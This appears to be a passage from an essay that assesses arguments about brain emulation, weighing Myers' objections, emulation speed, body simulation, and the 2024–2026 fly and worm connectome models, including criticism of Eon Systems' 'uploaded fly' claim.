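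Computer models of the same circuit show that a general model of a cell type can be wrong about every member of the type. In 2002 Golowasch and colleagues generated many model neurons with different amounts of each ion channel and picked out those that fired a single spike in each burst. A neuron built from that group's average values fired three. In 2004 Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of the fast rhythm's circuit and found that very different combinations of synaptic strengths and ion channels produced almost the same rhythm.

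The second result makes it easier to build a working brain, because many sets of values will do, but it is less helpful for copying a particular brain. Real crab circuits that behave alike at ordinary temperatures can fail in different ways when they get too hot. An emulation tuned until it behaved normally might likewise differ from the original in untested situations.

### How close is close enough?

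Myers' argument that a copy must match one individual is strong here because general models can supply only what people have in common. Everything that distinguishes one person from others has to come from the scan.

However, the argument does not establish which physical details make people different. Myers went straight from saying that the specifics matter to saying that a copy must match individual molecules and ion concentrations. Ion concentrations are a much worse candidate than wiring, because every healthy brain keeps them within similar limits and they change constantly in the same person.

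One reader objected in 2015 that a copy need only be as close to you as the person who went to sleep last night is to the one who woke up this morning. Myers replied that last night's person was just as intricate and specific as this morning's, whereas the errors in a copy would not produce an earlier version of anybody. He then allowed that the brain might tolerate some "slop". If the synaptic endings were within a tenth of a micrometre of their proper places, the ions within a fraction of a micromolar, and the right proteins in roughly the right positions, the result might be approximately you. But it would be you after a nearly fatal electric shock, a fall from a building and a hammer blow to the head, and he doubted that anybody could achieve even that.

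This concession turns a demand for an exact copy into a question about how much error a brain can tolerate, which experiments could help to answer. Myers' own limits are not convincing. A fraction of a micromolar would be a very loose standard for calcium, because a resting neuron contains only about a tenth of a micromolar. It would be far too strict for potassium, which normally rises by hundreds of micromolar around active neurons without turning anyone into a different person. His electric shock is not a good example either. Patients who have electroconvulsive therapy often lose memories from around the time of treatment, but they remain recognisably themselves.

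Another reader, leerudolph, raised a more serious difficulty: many complex systems are not what mathematicians call structurally stable, so small changes to the rules that govern them can substantially alter their overall behaviour. Advocates of emulation reply that brains have to be robust, since they cope with noise, alcohol and the daily loss of synapses. Brains do tolerate scattered, random errors, which tend to cancel out, but a scanning error could be systematic. If software read every inhibitory synapse as 10 per cent weaker than it is, the simulation might have seizures.

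Neuroscientists have not settled this question. In a survey published in 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie questioned 312 of them, including specialists in how the brain stores memories. About 70 per cent agreed that patterns of connection and synaptic strengths mainly maintain long-term memories, but respondents did not agree on exactly which features or which scale matter. The median respondent gave about a 40 per cent chance that a successful emulation could in theory be built from the structure of a preserved brain. All three authors work on brain preservation or argue for it, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

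The median respondent also expected the first emulation of the worm *C. elegans* around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. The date for a human is within the "century or two" that Marcus allowed in 2015. But Miller, quoted by SelfAwarePatterns, suggested that a civilisation able to upload a preserved brain might be thousands or even millions of years away.

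## Would an emulated brain need a body, and could it run faster?

Myers' 2012 post quotes a passage about the slowness of nerve signals, which travel at 75 metres per second or less. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote the passage at the Singularity Institute, a Californian research group concerned with advanced AI, in a paper that Myers confused with the roadmap. They go on to claim that "software minds could be ported to faster hardware" and so think faster. Salamon (2011) had already made the point in nearly the same words. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed only that a successful emulation might run at a different speed from the original, and they expected early ones to run slower than a living brain if computing power was scarce.

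Myers objected that a faster clock would disrupt the timing on which neurons rely, including how synapses tire with use. But running a simulation faster does not change the timing within it. For an emulation at the electrical level, the roadmap assumed 10,000 steps per simulated second, so each step represents 0.1 milliseconds. At each step, the computer calculates the model's next state from its present one. If two signals reach a neuron 3 milliseconds apart in simulated time, the second arrives 30 steps after the first. Running the program 1,000 times faster than life shortens those 30 steps to 3 microseconds of real time, but the model neuron still receives the signals 30 steps apart and responds in the same way. Likewise, a synapse that needs 200 milliseconds to recover does so after 2,000 steps, however fast the computer runs.

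Neuroscientists already rely on a simulation's internal timing being independent of clock speed whenever they run one slower than real time. The roadmap describes a supercomputer that took 5,942 seconds, about 100 minutes, to simulate one second of activity in a network of 22 million model neurons. If changing the clock speed upset the timing, that simulation would have failed too.

Marcus Ranum, one of Myers' readers, defended him by arguing that an accurate simulation of a V-8 engine would blow up if run at 10,000 revolutions per minute. Another reader, Andrew G., replied that simulating an engine at 1,000 revolutions per minute and running the program ten times faster is not the same as simulating an engine at 10,000. Ranum withdrew the point, but Myers held to his, writing that a brain has no simple speed control because it is non-linear and its parts do not all scale together. This is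 a good reason not to speed up a living brain, since warming one, for example, speeds up its ion channels much more than it speeds up diffusion. But running an emulation on a faster computer does not change these rates relative to one another.

### Inputs from outside

Myers also argued that, although a programmer could set the time scale arbitrarily, inputs from outside would then no longer match it, and that a human brain cut off from all input would go insane.

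Shulman had answered this earlier in the same thread. If the computer also simulates the body and surroundings, it can speed them up by the same factor as the brain, so they all stay synchronized. He accepted that people outside the simulation could not interact with such an emulation in real time, but they could still exchange text, audio and video files with it.

Myers was wrong that running an emulation faster would disrupt the brain's internal timing, but right that it would put the emulation out of sync with anything outside the simulation. At 1,000 times normal speed, a ten-second wait for somebody's answer would feel like nearly three hours to an emulated person. A robot leg that took a tenth of a second to move would seem to take 100 seconds. An emulation with a physical body would therefore have to run at roughly the speed of a living brain.

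The speed of light also limits how far apart an emulation's processors can be, which Myers did not mention. Sandberg and Bostrom put the shortest signalling delay across the brain at about one millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so the processors of a real-time emulation could be no further apart than that without adding delays. At 1,000 times normal speed the limit shrinks to 300 metres, and at a million times to 30 centimetres. Shulman expected that adding processors would increase speed because neurons work in parallel, but Sandberg and Bostrom identify communication between processors as a major bottleneck.

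Advocates still make the claim about speed, sometimes carelessly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Michael Andregg (2026), chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that wants to emulate brains, wrote that an upload could run faster than real time and noted that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. But a computer needs many operations to imitate one neuron. By the roadmap's figures, simulating the electrical state of a single neuron for one second takes about 100 billion operations. A processor that performed a billion operations a second would need 100 seconds to simulate that one second.

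### The body and its surroundings

Myers asked his readers whether they really thought they could understand the brain "in complete isolation from physiology, endocrinology, and sensation". Sandberg and Bostrom did not think so, and cited research from the 1960s in which people deprived of sensation or movement developed intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days. Their design therefore connected the brain model to a body model, which would turn the brain's motor signals into movement and send sensations back, and an environment model, which would respond to what the body did. Alternatively, the emulation could control a robot or a living body.

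They distinguished adequate models from convincing ones. An adequate body and environment would give the brain enough input to function and let researchers test it, while a convincing one would feel almost the same as the original. They thought video-game technology might already be adequate for early tests, but that people might find such a world confining if they had to live in it.

The roadmap estimated that simulating the muscles of a whole body would take about a hundred trillion operations per second, and a convincing environment several hundred trillion. Together, they would need less than a ten-millionth of the computing power required to simulate the brain itself at the electrical level. Body chemistry also looked manageable, with perhaps 2,500 compounds whose levels mostly change over seconds or longer.

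These figures are a better answer to the worry about computing power than to Myers, because a programmer has to know what a hormone does to the brain before simulating it, however little computing that takes. One of his readers, writing as Cuttlefish, made the point by asking whether the people who found bodies so easy to simulate could start with a working pancreas for his son. A Gizmodo article on which Sandberg advised also acknowledged that it is not simple to know which features of the body an emulation would need.

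The spinal cord, for example, learns, so a scan of the brain alone would miss whatever control of movement a person had stored in it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested attaching a generic cord and letting the brain adapt, but warned that this might take months of simulated time, during which the body would be practically paralysed. Scanning the person's own cord would add only about 13.5 million neurons, a tiny fraction of the number in the brain. They also observed that people with spinal injuries do not lose their identity, which suggests that a poor body would be a hardship for an emulated person but would not necessarily change who they are.

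Some of Myers' readers went much further than he did. Cuttlefish argued that consciousness consists of interactions with the world over time, so even a perfect scan would be like one frame of a very long film. Another reader compared studying a brain without its world to doing literary criticism by performing an autopsy on the author's typewriter. If they are right, a brain alone cannot produce a mind. Myers made the weaker claim that a brain needs input from a body and a world, which a good enough simulation could in principle supply.

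Dreams count against the stronger view, as another reader pointed out. People can be vividly conscious while asleep, with very little sensory input. Cuttlefish could reply that a dreamer has had years of contact with the world, but a brain copied from an adult would have had that too. His argument would rule out uploading only if simulated surroundings could not replace the real ones, and he did not show that.

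### The nematode

Simulated animals offer a more practical test. Myers wrote in 2012 that "we can't model a nematode with a grand total of 959 cells". Shulman agreed that existing models were weak. He added that researchers would already have solved the biggest problems if they could emulate the nervous system of *C. elegans* well enough to make a robot worm behave indistinguishably from a real one.

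Nobody has yet reproduced a worm's full range of behaviour, including what it learns, in a simulation. OpenWorm, an open-science project, has been building a simulated worm for more than a decade. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues published a model that joined part of the worm's nervous system to a body and a simulated environment, and it wriggled towards food in a zigzag much as real worms do. But in 2026 a scientist who reviewed *The digital sphinx*, a paper on simulated animals, described modelling of the worm's nervous system and behaviour as "largely unsatisfying".

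Myers' remark was too sweeping if he meant any model at all, since simple ones existed in 2012, but it still holds for a faithful copy. Researchers published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, so slow scanning is not the obstacle. They still lack good measurements of how strongly each neuron affects the next and how each one responds, which a wiring diagram does not provide.

### The fly brain model of 2024

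Work on the fruit fly has produced a more encouraging result. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They took the connections from a connectome and set the strength of each one by the number of synapses between the two neurons. They treated each neuron as either excitatory, making others more likely to fire, or inhibitory, making them less likely to, based on the neurotransmitter it appeared to release.

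Every model neuron followed the same simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Incoming signals raised or lowered its voltage, which leaked back towards its resting level. If the voltage crossed a threshold, the neuron fired and reset. The model left out the shapes of neurons and most of their chemistry.

When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons involved in feeding. Activating touch-sensing neurons on the antennae revealed a pathway for grooming. The team tested predictions by switching particular neurons on or off in living flies, and most were correct. This is good evidence that wiring contains a lot of information about function, and it counts against Myers' view that a copy made without understanding the whole brain has to include every molecule.

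It is much weaker evidence that such a model could stand in for a particular fly. The model cannot learn, and it has no hormones or hunger, even though hunger changes how a real fly responds to sugar. Hormones and hunger are the bodily influences Myers had in mind when he mentioned physiology and endocrinology.

### Eon Systems' "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and looked for food beside a flickering image of its brain. Andregg announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, which he called "a real uploaded animal" with 91 per cent "behavior accuracy", but he did not explain how Eon had measured this. He admitted that the fly could not form long-term memories and that the connectome left out the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body.

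Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body from the Swiss university EPFL. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston (2026) described the system in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates sensory neurons in the brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. Eon's software reads a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands out of the brain and translates their activity into instructions such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom". Controllers in the body model carry out the instruction, the fly's senses register the change, and the cycle repeats.

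The controllers could already produce walking movements. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps, and Eon's model included none of them. Zeleznikow-Johnston pointed out that a short script could replace the whole connectome (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk) and the video would look much the same. He advocates brain preservation, so he had no obvious reason to play down a real upload.

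Others on his side of the argument also objected. Hayworth called the video misleading, and Carboncopies asked for agreed definitions and tests of success in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*. Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems published a more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

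Fly neuroscientists made a similar complaint in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed, saying that the system was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

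The missing nerve cord may be a temporary problem, because *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of a male fly's nervous system that includes the cord. But a more complete connectome would not by itself show that it was producing the movement.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington demonstrated this with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated fly the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*. The model randomly mixed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A separate artificial neural network then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 joint motors in the fly's legs.

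The researchers left the worm's wiring fixed and trained only the network between it and the legs. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Here, the score depended on matching the recorded joint movements of real flies. The result walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

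It worked because the legs' own rhythm fed back into the worm's neurons, which then produced a variety of rhythmic signals. A trained network can combine enough such signals into commands for walking. Brunton and colleagues argued that a randomly connected network would have worked as well, and called their creation "biologically meaningless".

The study's three reviewers accepted the warning but not all of the reasoning. One pointed out that the team had not tried a random or shuffled network, so the claim that it would do as well was untested. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the model might have been using a real feature of the worm's wiring. The third suspected that the result would be harder to repeat with visual navigation than with walking. These criticisms are fair. The team also could not test Eon's method directly, because Eon had published so few details. Still,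 one counterexample is enough to show that a model can produce lifelike walking with the wrong animal's brain.

The third reviewer also asked how the researchers would have known their model was useless if they hadn't built it that way on purpose. One check is to swap in a random network and see whether the behaviour persists. Another is to silence particular neurons in both the model and a living animal and compare the effects. Shiu's model passed some of these silencing tests in 2024, before it had a body, and those results are better evidence for emulation than the video of the walking fly.
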